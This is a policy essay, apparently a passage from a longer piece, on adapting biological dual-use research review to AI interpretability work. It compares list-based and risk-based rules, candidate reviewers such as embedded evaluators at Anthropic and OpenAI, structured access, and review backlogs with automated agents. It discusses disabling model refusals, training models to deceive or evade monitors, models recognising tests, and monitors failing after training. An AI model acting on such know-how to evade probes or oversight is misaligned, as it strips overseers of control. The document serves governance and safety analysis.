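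The analogy is strained in the rows on host range and susceptibility. A model that loses its safeguards is not a victim in the way an infected animal is. Manipulating users exploits a weakness they already have, whereas the biological outcome makes a population more susceptible than it was. A drafter could drop both rows without losing much, since the rows on refusals and harmful abilities would cover the worst cases.

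The last row is the most important one for a ban on AI that improves AI, but it has no useful parallel in biology. A germ that spreads faster is worse for nearly everyone, whereas a model that reasons better is useful to most of its users, though it may also be better at writing malware or evading monitors. If a government copied the seven biological outcomes and changed only the nouns, its list would omit capability gains, which the ban was meant to prevent. Adding them would make the list too broad, because almost any repair to a model makes it slightly more capable.

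A rule therefore needs a minimum size for the gain, and figures in the commentary on the draft treaty could help set one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a discovery that halves it is equivalent to about seven and a half months of ordinary progress, and one that cuts it by 10 per cent is equivalent to about five weeks. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. A government could restrict discoveries equivalent to more than, say, six months of progress.

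Small savings add up, however. If eleven projects each cut the computing power needed by 10 per cent, and their savings could be combined, the total needed would fall by more than two-thirds. That is over a year of ordinary progress, although each project alone would be well below the six-month limit. AI systems that run many small experiments would make this kind of accumulation more likely.

### What could replace the list of germs?

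The 2012 life-science policy needed both a list of biological agents and a list of effects. In interpretability research, the natural equivalent of a biological agent is the model under study, and there are at least four ways to decide which models the rule covers.

Officials could list models by name. Scher discusses this option for controlling which models chips may run, and thinks a list of approved models is favoured over a list of forbidden ones because testers can't easily rule out that a model can do restricted research. An approved list for interpretability might name older and weaker models that anyone could study freely. Officials would then treat unfamiliar models with caution, whereas the 2012 policy did not cover unlisted germs. But developers release new models all the time, and users modify them. Officials would have to decide how much retraining turns an approved model into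 a new one.

A threshold on training computation does not require naming specific items, as a list does. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They use computation instead because it is relatively easy to define and measure. However, the threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations next year will match one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ today.

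Measured capability looks more promising as a criterion for interpretability research than for training. Interpretability researchers usually study a model that already exists, so testers could measure its abilities before the project starts. Pannu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for biological models. But testers can much more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Scher reports that nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on a model's capabilities, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

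Finally, the rule could apply to anyone with access to a powerful model's weights, since people need that access to disable a refusal mechanism from the inside or to use a probe to train the model. Access to a closed model's weights is fairly easy to check. But the rule would cover outside auditors as well as the developer's staff, and auditors are among the people an exemption should help. If the weights are public, the rule would cover anyone who downloaded them.

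For harms that stay with the model, such as disabled refusals, measured capability is probably the best of the four options. None of them works well for general capability gains, because a discovery made in a weak model can improve a strong one. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing capacity to develop, or around 10²¹ operations in total. The draft treaty would start monitoring a training run at ten times that number of operations.

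Those innovations did not generally come from interpretability, but a useful idea about a model's internals would not obviously need a larger model or more chips. The mousepox experiment likewise mattered mainly for what it implied about a different virus.

### Five projects under two rules

To compare the two kinds of rule, suppose a government writes one of each. The list-based rule follows the 2012 life-science policy. It covers a project only if it uses a model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and has a reasonable prospect of producing one of the outcomes in the right-hand part of the table above, including a capability gain of any size. A committee must review every covered project.

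The risk-based rule follows the 2026 policy and applies to any model. A project needs a review if it has a non-trivial chance of producing one of those outcomes and the result could seriously harm society. The rule prohibits a project that aims at such an outcome or has a substantial risk of producing it. In the table, "frontier" models are above the threshold of 10²⁴ operations and "small" models are below it.

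| Project | List-based rule | Risk-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Label the features of a small open model | Not covered: the model is too small | Unrestricted: a serious outcome is unlikely |
| Trace an error in a frontier model to its cause | Covered: the repair would improve a listed model | Probably unrestricted: most such gains are too small to harm society |
| Build a deception probe for a frontier model | Not covered unless the team trains the model to deceive | Probably unrestricted, but reviewable if the team trains the model to deceive or publishes a way around the probe |
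| Find redundant components in a small model that suggest a cheaper design | Not covered: the model is too small | Reviewable if a large saving is plausible; prohibited if the team is aiming for one |
| Use an internal signal as a training reward in a small model | Not covered: the model is too small | Reviewable or prohibited, depending on how widely the method would work |

Suppose an AI agent writes a short description of every neuron in a small model that anyone can download. Neither rule would restrict the project. A few of the descriptions might help someone disable the model's refusals, but a weak model without refusals isn't much help to a criminal.

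Suppose a frontier model sometimes answers in the wrong language, and researchers use its activations to find out why. The list-based rule requires a review because the model is powerful and the repair will make it better, which seems excessive for such a fault. Under the risk-based rule, a reviewer would ask whether the repaired model could do serious harm that the faulty one could not, and would normally answer no. The answer might change if the fault had been stopping the model from finishing long research tasks. But the team may not know how much the repair will improve the model until it has found the cause.

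**Building a deception probe.** Researchers need examples of deception to train the probe. They could get them by putting the model in staged situations or by training a copy of it to deceive. Both rules treat the second method more strictly, and Starace and colleagues would probably put it at level 3 or above, as they did the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. The team must also decide how much to publish, since a detailed description could help someone evade the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends withholding details where the potential harm warrants it, and working with developers to fix a deployed model's flaws before describing them publicly. According to the paper, dual use does not justify restricting interpretability research itself. For this project, conditions on the deceptive copy and on publication would address most of the danger without stopping anyone from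 building the probe.

**Finding a cheaper design.** Suppose researchers studying a small model discover that a third of its attention heads do almost nothing. A developer might conclude that future models could omit them and be cheaper to train. The list-based rule does not cover this project. The risk-based rule covers it only if someone foresees the saving. A team that only wanted to know what each head does could honestly sign a negative attestation, then find the redundant heads a month later.

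Even then, reviewers would struggle to judge how likely harm is. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* cites the state-space model H3 as evidence that understanding models helps people improve them, but doubts that H3 itself will do much to speed up AI. Scher similarly reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones. A reviewer could reasonably put the chance of a large saving at 2 per cent or at 20 per cent.

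The whitelist in the draft treaty would bar developers from using the new design in a training run above 10²² operations until officials had approved it. This would make it harder to turn the discovery into a powerful model, though it would not stop the discovery itself or its use in smaller runs.

**Using an internal signal as a reward.** Suppose a team trains a small model with a probe that detects false statements, much as Prasad and colleagues did with Gemma. The list-based rule again does not cover the project because the model is small, although the method might work equally well on a large one. Under the risk-based rule, the answer depends on whether greater truthfulness counts as a capability gain. If it does, the team is aiming at a listed outcome, and the rule prohibits the project if the gain could have serious consequences. A reviewer might clear the project if they think the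 method will only reduce factual errors, but would not if they expect developers to use it for training on many kinds of open-ended tasks. The reviewer also has to consider whether the probe will still work as a monitor after training.

The two rules give different results for tracing errors, finding cheaper designs and training with internal signals. The list-based rule classifies these projects by how powerful the researchers' model is, and the risk-based rule by what people could do with what the research produces. Under the list-based rule, routine repairs to strong models therefore need review, while researchers can develop powerful training methods on weak models without it. The risk-based rule ranks the projects more sensibly, but its result is clear only for labelling features. Experts in the study by Godbold and colleagues often disagreed even about finished virus papers, so there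 is little reason to expect people judging AI proposals to agree more often.

### Listing actions instead of models

A list could name actions instead of models or outcomes. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban defined by the final outcome is no use because the law has to intervene before a catastrophe. It proposes setting precise limits on the steps that lead to that outcome, as nuclear treaties do, and warns that companies will find ways around vague definitions.

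Drafters could not simply write "interpretability" on the permitted side of such a list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field's unsolved questions, includes "What is interpretability?" among them. But they could list specific things that an interpretability team might do, for example:

- using a measurement of a model's internals to decide how training changes its weights;
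- disabling a model's refusals or restoring an ability that its developers removed;
- training a model to deceive people or evade a monitor; and
- testing whether a new design or training method needs less computing power.

An inspector could usually check for these actions in a project's code and experiment records without predicting the results. Training with an internal signal would be on the list whatever the size of the model. Labelling features would not be on the list, nor would tracing an error if the team only investigated the error. A team building a deception probe would need permission only if it trained a deceptive model.

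The list would also cover some plainly useful work, including Prasad and colleagues' project on truthfulness and Bhalla and colleagues' project on flattery. A ban on every listed action would stop both, so it makes more sense to use the list as a trigger for review.

The more efficient design would still be a problem. The list covers testing it but not noticing that a third of the heads do almost nothing, so the researchers could publish that observation freely and someone beyond the inspectors' reach could run the test. How much this matters depends on an old disagreement among AI safety researchers. In the 2023 discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one commenter compared interpretability to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs. On this view, any insight deep enough to help control a model will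 also help improve it, and people may not learn which use benefits more until years after publication.

Another participant thought that researchers are unlikely to improve training by accident, because many people are already trying to do it on purpose and find it hard. The history of induction heads supports the second view. But in 2023 a person had to read the paper, see the implication and build the model. An AI agent can now go through published observations about model internals and test the promising ones, which makes it riskier to leave such observations off the list.

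## Who would review the borderline cases, and what would they weigh?

A borderline pathogen project goes first to the university's own committee, the institutional review entity (IRE), and then to a national one, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB). Researchers must cooperate with both to get federal money. A few companies own most frontier AI models and pay for their own research, so a government could not stop an interpretability project there by withholding a grant. Reviewers would also need the companies to give them some access to the models, since they could hardly judge a study of a model's internals without it.

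Borderline cases could go to a committee inside the laboratory, outside assessors who work there, a government body, or a body created by treaty.

### A committee inside the laboratory

The nearest equivalent of the IRE is a committee of the company's own staff. Its members would understand the work and could read the agent's code and experiment records on the day they asked for them. However, conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid than at a university, which can appoint a biologist from another department who may gain nothing from a colleague's flu study. The harm the committee would guard against is a capability gain, but AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which such a gain makes more valuable.

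A company can reduce this problem by placing the committee above its managers. According to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI did so that year by making its Safety and Security Committee an oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. The committee oversees safety measures for developing and deploying models, so it would need a wider remit to judge a single interpretability study.

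Stanford University has tried committee review on computing research. Its Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in 2021, applied to a large AI grant programme. Applicants had to write down the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. A panel of academics from several disciplines then worked through the statement with them, and applicants had to finish this process before they received any money. After a year, everyone who answered a survey was willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. Stanford later extended the review to other grant programmes.

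Researchers will evidently tolerate such a review, and some change their plans because of it. Whether those changes made anyone safer is unknown, since the survey measured only what researchers thought. The panel's power also came from the grant, so a company committee would need a substitute. The obvious one is to withhold computing power until the committee approves the project.

### Assessors from outside

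In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the material relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders therefore see the material and report their conclusions. Evaluators should have the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, and should not own shares in the company.

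Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto their reports. This improves on the earlier terms, under which Anthropic had the right to block publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) altogether, although it did not do so.

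METR's biggest study of Anthropic so far shows how much redaction can matter. Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with some fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

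METR was still able to publish an uncomfortable opinion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers can see that METR was willing to say so, but they can't check whether it was right.

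Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers", while accepting that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the refusal strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

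The exchange shows a problem that is much milder in biology. A dual-use reviewer might want to withhold a finding that would speed up other developers, and a company would want to keep the same finding from its competitors. Even if Anthropic's reason was sincere, an outsider couldn't tell whether the redactions protected the public or the business.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different task:

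- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, and sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect things like deception and reward hacking.
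- Goodfire is analysing model internals to monitor and debug training.

The evaluators may publish, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and delay publication. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't let OpenAI demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the individual staff and that Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full version. Transluce also plans to report which access requests OpenAI turned down.

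Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says it does not have it. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

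Goodfire is the only one of the four whose task is mainly interpretability, but it would be an odd choice of reviewer. Its findings go mostly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Under a ban on AI that improves AI, someone else would have to review projects like debugging a frontier training run from the inside.

Early access inside the company is a large advantage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model may do serious damage inside the company long before its release. The biosecurity advisers on the bird flu papers also saw the work late, when the papers were ready for print. But none of the published terms let an assessor stop an experiment. To act as reviewers, METR or Apollo would need a contract or a law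 that kept certain projects from starting without their approval.

### Governments and treaties

A government body could have that power, because a legislature can make it a crime to run a restricted project without permission. It would have more trouble with access and staff. Byrne's committee has so far had to ask for a document that METR's employees could already read, so a reviewing body would want a clear legal right to see models, code and records. It would also have to keep them secret, and could follow METR's practice. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

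MIRI's draft treaty would have a division of an international technical body classify research. Of the four candidates, only this one could treat laboratories in different countries alike. If one country reviewed planning studies and another did not, a company could move the work to the country without review. But reviewers from a rival country would be reading about the internals of the world's most capable models, and every government would worry about what information they took home.

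| Reviewer | Expertise | Access | Independence | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee inside the laboratory | High | Full | Low: the company employs the members | Yes, while managers or the board support it |
| Embedded assessors | High, but few people | Whatever the company agrees to | Partial: some take no payment, but all need the company's cooperation | None so far |
| Government body | Would have to compete with companies for staff | Needs a legal right | Good towards companies, less so towards the government's own aims | Yes, if a law grants it |
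| Treaty body | Would draw on member countries | Needs the consent of the host country | Good towards any one company or country | Through member governments |

### Neither patrons nor adversaries

Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter for dual-use pathogen data, one that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them. NIH has administered many of the rules for American biology while being the world's largest funder of basic research, and has delegated much of the judging to committees inside universities. This protected scientists from political interference but left decisions about risk to people who had reasons to want the research done. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to create an independent board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board's rules would bind private companies as well as grant holders.

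The 2026 policy only partly meets that standard. The ITPRB is separate from the university and the researcher, but the funding agencies set it up, and the agency that wants to fund a project makes the final decision.

AI companies fail the test more badly than NIH does. NIH pays for a flu study but does not usually own the virus, employ the scientist or profit from the result. An AI company pays for the interpretability research, owns the model, employs the researchers and profits from the result, so a committee of its employees would be very far from neutral.

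Embedded assessors are harder to classify. METR takes no payment for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce takes none for its work at OpenAI, so neither company is a patron of that work in the ordinary sense. But an organisation that exists to examine frontier models can't do much without access, and the company can end that access. Gyges (2026) presses this point in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers "No". METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

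That comparison is fair about the ties, but a rule as strict as an accountant's might leave nobody competent to serve. The field is small, and nearly everyone who could judge a study of a frontier model's internals has worked at one of the companies or with people who do. Requiring reviewers to disclose their ties and barring them from taking a job at the company for some time afterwards would be more practical. OpenAI's programme already includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

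Funding will become a bigger issue if this work grows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. A levy on all developers, distributed by an outside body, would weaken the financial link between a company and the people who judge it.

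Hostile reviewers are a danger too, though the AI debate mentions them less. A panel of people who think frontier AI should not exist could find a capability risk in any interpretability project, and a vague rule would usually make it hard to prove them wrong. Competitors would have a motive to delay each other's work. Governments might favor or oppose a company, since they buy AI models and want their own companies to stay ahead, but sometimes quarrel with them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a guaranteed deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone other than the original reviewers, which would help against all of these problems. They cite the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. These committees can take months to decide and sometimes give obscure reasons, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

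A mixture would probably work better than any single candidate. The company's committee could prepare the case, embedded assessors could check that the description matched what was happening on the machines, and a government panel with a legal mandate could decide. Until a law gives a panel that mandate, the company makes the decision.

### Reviewing a study of how a model plans

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to find out how its most capable model plans long tasks, such as writing a large program. The agent would have the model's weights and record activations while the model worked. It would then form a hypothesis about where the plan was represented, change the activations there, and check whether the model's later steps changed. Researchers did something like this by hand when they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the couplet about a carrot. In this case, the agent would choose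 each experiment after seeing the results of the last.

The benefit could be large. If overseers could read a model's plans before it acted on them, they might catch a plan to disable a monitor. They could also check whether the model follows the plan it writes down, which matters more as models write down less of their reasoning.

The same knowledge could also increase capabilities, because an agent that learns where a plan is represented may also learn where it breaks down. Perhaps the model's plan for a program with forty parts weakens after the twenty-fifth, and the later parts no longer fit together. A developer could then train the model by rewarding it for keeping the signal strong. If that worked, the model would get better at long tasks of every kind, including AI research, and the monitor might stop working because training had changed the signal it relied on.

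Reviewers drawn from the wider field might not think to look for this. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed language technology researchers about how easily others could misuse the technology. Interpretability scored 3.0 out of 5, below dialogue systems (3.8) and practical applications of language technology (4.3). The harms that respondents associated with interpretability were manipulation and "ethics washing", or using the appearance of ethics as cover. The 2022 survey had only 48 complete responses, and it asked about malicious use, which doesn't include a developer making a better model.

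The panel should next ask whether a safer study would answer the same question, as reviewers of pandemic research do. The agent could start with an older model whose abilities are already widespread. It could look only for plans to evade oversight, not at the quality of ordinary planning. The company could keep the agent off the internet and prevent it from changing any weights. Each of these restrictions has a drawback. An older model may not make long plans, and plans to evade oversight may be represented in the same place as every other plan, in which case the narrower study would reveal nearly as much as the broader one.

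The panel could then choose among five decisions, some of which it could combine:

- **Approve the study as proposed.** This makes sense if similar work on equally capable models is already public.
- **Change the design.** The panel could require the older model first and forbid any training on the signals the agent finds.
- **Restrict access to the results.** Named overseers would get the monitoring tool, while the team that trains new models would not.
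- **Delay publication.** A delay of some months would let other laboratories install monitors before anyone published the details.
- **Refuse.** This would be reasonable if the main aim were to improve planning, or if the company could not keep the results from its training team.

A sensible panel would probably change the design and restrict the results. It could not calculate that decision, because a better chance of catching a dangerous plan and a few months of capability progress have no common unit. Two careful reviewers could therefore agree on every fact here and still vote differently.

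Delaying publication also does less than it would in biology. Reviewers there fear people outside the laboratory, and withholding the details of a modified flu virus keeps those people from getting them. In this case, the people best able to use the finding to build a stronger model work for the company that made it, so delaying only the public paper would give that company a head start. The important restriction is on what the company's own teams share with each other, and an embedded assessor could see whether staff respected it much better than a government office could.

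### Use without a copy

Reviewers who want a result to be useful but hard to misuse can turn to structured access, which lets outsiders use a model or a result without receiving a copy. Health researchers already work this way. Bloomfield and colleagues describe trusted research environments, such as England's OpenSAFELY, where approved users submit code to run on the data on secured computers, and only outputs that pass a check can leave. For dangerous pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also prevent the weights of any model trained there from leaving.

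In the planning study's case, a university researcher could test the monitor by sending in a set of tasks. The company's computers would run the model on them and report how often the monitor gave a correct warning. The researcher would never have the weights, the activations or the monitor, so they could not use any of these to train a model. The company could log every request and limit the number, since someone with unlimited tries could gradually work out what the monitor responds to.

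Secured access works well for things that people have to run, such as a probe, but badly for ideas. If the finding is that plans fade after the twenty-fifth step because one component overwrites them, someone can convey it in a sentence, and securing the computer won't contain it after that. If the company decides who gets access, critics may wait a long time for an account, so the neutral-arbiter test applies to access decisions as much as to approvals. Cost is also an obstacle, and Bloomfield and colleagues want public money for a shared platform so that small laboratories can take part.

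Secrecy also hinders safety research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. In a mature field, the public can accept an inspector's certificate because it knows what the inspector checked, but researchers in this field still disagree about what to check and need to see each other's evidence to make progress. Cotra's argument favours publishing how well the planning monitor works and how it fails, even if the panel withholds the method for finding the signal.

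### What reviewers cannot know beforehand

The panel can only forecast what capabilities the research might produce. The agent may find nothing, find a signal that works only on rhymes, or find the overwriting component on the second day. Kaffee and colleagues note that researchers can often identify harms more clearly once they have produced something, although their respondents mostly thought about misuse while choosing a topic or writing up their work. The research on induction heads seemed purely explanatory until engineers drew on it to design new architectures.

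The panel can deal with part of this by approving the study in stages. It might allow the work on the older model, then require a second decision before the agent studies the newest one. It can also set conditions for stopping. For example, the agent might have to halt and notify the company's committee if it finds any internal signal that predicts how well the model will complete a task, because such a signal could serve as a training reward. The 2026 life-science policy imposes a similar duty for unexpected results.

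Halting the research does less good here, though. A flu team that stops can lock the virus in a freezer while officials decide what to do. When the planning agent stops, the panel can restrict access to its code and its monitor, but the engineers who have read its report will remember which component to fix.

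## Could review keep pace with automated research?

The panel could review the planning study carefully because it had only one study to consider. AI agents can run hundreds of such investigations at once, and each can lead to experiments that nobody planned. No committee could read them all beforehand. A committee could instead review the limits set on the agents. Somebody would then have to make sure the agents stayed within those limits, and an agent could still discover something dangerous without crossing any.

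### How much research can agents do?

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 followed the same procedure for every neuron, so a reviewer could have assessed the whole project from a description of that procedure.

Newer systems devise their own tests. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, which proposes a meaning for a feature, writes test cases, measures how the feature responds, collects criticism from a language model and revises the proposal. Four rounds take 13 model calls and cost about 0.6 US cents per feature with a small, cheap model. Analyzing a thousand features would cost about $6, or less than $125 with frontier models.

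Longer projects are cheap too. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) lists $449 in model fees for 34 runs, about $13 each, in which Claude Opus 5.5 worked on algorithmic and language tasks. That excludes the cost of computing power for running the models under study. Earlier exploratory runs, which the paper does not report, cost about twice as much as the final runs. Measured by cost, about two-thirds of the agents' work on those tasks is therefore missing from the finished paper.

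People often supervise such agents only by setting the task and judging the result. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can find features without help, ten agents each attempted 20 tasks three times, for a total of 600 investigations. Each agent decided how many queries to make and when to stop, so a reviewer could not have known beforehand how many experiments the agents would run.

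Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more ambitious project that tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A team of AI agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

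Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, "led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at the same time, though none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The estimate covers all kinds of AI research, so it gives only a rough idea of how much interpretability research agents do.

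Physical experiments slow laboratory science, but interpretability doesn't need them. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI agent that directed a chemistry project of 23 experiments at €8.81 each, more than it would cost to explain a thousand features with InterpAgent. Each experiment also used up chemicals and equipment time. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect physical testing to hold research back as the cost of generating ideas falls to almost nothing, and fields where a computer can check the results to advance faster. An interpretability agent can test its ideas on the same kind of computers it runs on. Its pace depends mainly on how many chips the company gives it and, under a ban with exemptions, on the reviewers.

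### A 90-day review at a thousand experiments a day

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 interpretability experiments a day and 1 per cent of them need review. Ten new cases reach the panel each day. If each case takes 90 days, the time that US policy gives the ITPRB for a pathogen project, the number waiting settles at

*cases waiting = arrivals per day × days per case = 10 × 90 = 900.*

This assumes that the panel finishes ten cases a day. If it finishes only two, the backlog grows by eight a day and reaches 2,920 after a year. A case that arrives then will wait four years. By comparison, NIH referred four projects for pandemic review in about seven and a half years.

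Hiring more reviewers would stop the backlog from growing, but each case would still take 90 days, and an agent often needs one result before it can choose the next experiment. Suppose the planning study consists of 200 ten-minute experiments run in sequence. Without review, the agent would finish in about 33 hours. If each experiment has a 1 per cent chance of needing review, the study would stop twice on average and take about six months. It would have a 13 per cent chance of finishing without a stop. The agent could do other work during the reviews, but overseers would have to wait for the monitor that the study was supposed to give them.

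Review delays would give a company a strong reason to redesign its experiments so that they fall just below the threshold for review. Some redesigns would make the research safer, but others would only split a worrying experiment into several that look harmless.

### What should the panel review?

Whether review could keep pace also depends on what counts as an experiment. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce human analyses of circuits, which are groups of components that perform a task together. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 for each analysis of a component. A regulator could count this as 6,382 experiments, about 450 analyses or one project. The agent did about as well as a simpler one-shot system, so the number of calls is a poor guide to how much anyone learned.

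A panel could review individual experiments, whole projects, the tools that agents use, or standing protocols, which authorise a type of work in advance. For example, a standing protocol might let agents label the features of any model on an approved list, provided they don't change the model's weights.

| Unit of review | Cases for the panel | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Ten a day in the example above | A series of harmless-looking experiments that together make models more capable |
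| Project | Between a few a month and two a day, depending on how the risky experiments are spread | Changes that the agent makes after approval |
| Tool | Perhaps a few a year | A new use for an approved tool, such as turning a monitoring probe into a training reward |
| Standing protocol | One for each type of work, plus renewals | An important discovery that an agent makes by permitted steps |

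The estimate for projects ranges widely because risky experiments may be concentrated in a few projects. Suppose each day's 1,000 experiments belong to two new projects of 500 each. If the risky 1 per cent were scattered at random, almost every project would contain at least one, and the panel would have to review both new projects each day. With 90-day reviews, 180 projects would be waiting at any time. If the risky experiments all came from one project in twenty, a new case would arrive every ten days and only nine would be waiting. Clustering seems more likely, since a team that trains models on internal signals will do so repeatedly, while a team that labels features may never do so.

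Standing protocols therefore suit routine work like labelling, and project review suits studies that train a model on internal signals or try to disable its safeguards. It also makes sense to review tools, mainly to decide who may have them. Reviewing every experiment separately would be slow, and the panel would have trouble seeing the experiments' combined significance.

### Could software pick out the cases?

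Even under protocols and project reviews, someone has to notice work that belongs in a stricter category. The obvious approach is to have software screen everything and flag whatever looks worrying. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on 52,713 biology preprints, papers posted online before peer review.

Their program first searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms. It kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned DURC, three concerned pandemic potential, and the researchers devised the other five to pick up practical details such as how to grow an organism. GPT-4.1 scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and a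 paper was flagged if its average on any criterion reached 3.

GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. If the remaining papers were similar, it would have flagged about 550 in all, or roughly 1 per cent of the original collection. A human panel could review that many over a year or two, but it would need to know whether GPT-4.1 had flagged the right ones.

Sharma and colleagues checked that the model was not flagging everything. A random sample of 500 biology preprints that the keyword search had rejected scored 0.02 on average, and 500 from a server that mostly carries physics, mathematics and computer science scored 0.001. But these were easy cases. The researchers did not have people check the scores on a large scale, and they looked only at titles and abstracts, which usually leave out the methods someone would need to do harm.

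They also measured how consistently the model scored the same paper, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

*α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).*

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much the three scores for the same paper differ with how much they would differ by chance, if someone shuffled the scores among the papers. If the observed disagreement is a quarter of what chance would produce, alpha is 0.75. Alpha is 1 when the scores are perfectly consistent and 0 when they are no more consistent than chance. The version for ordered scores treats a 0 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 2 and a 3. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

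GPT-4.1's alpha was below 0.80 on all 17 criteria. It was highest, at 0.797, on whether the research could make an agent more harmful, and lowest, at 0.332, on synthesis routes. Eight criteria reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding. These figures may understate agreement a little, because when nearly every paper scores 0, chance disagreement is small and a few inconsistent scores lower alpha a lot.

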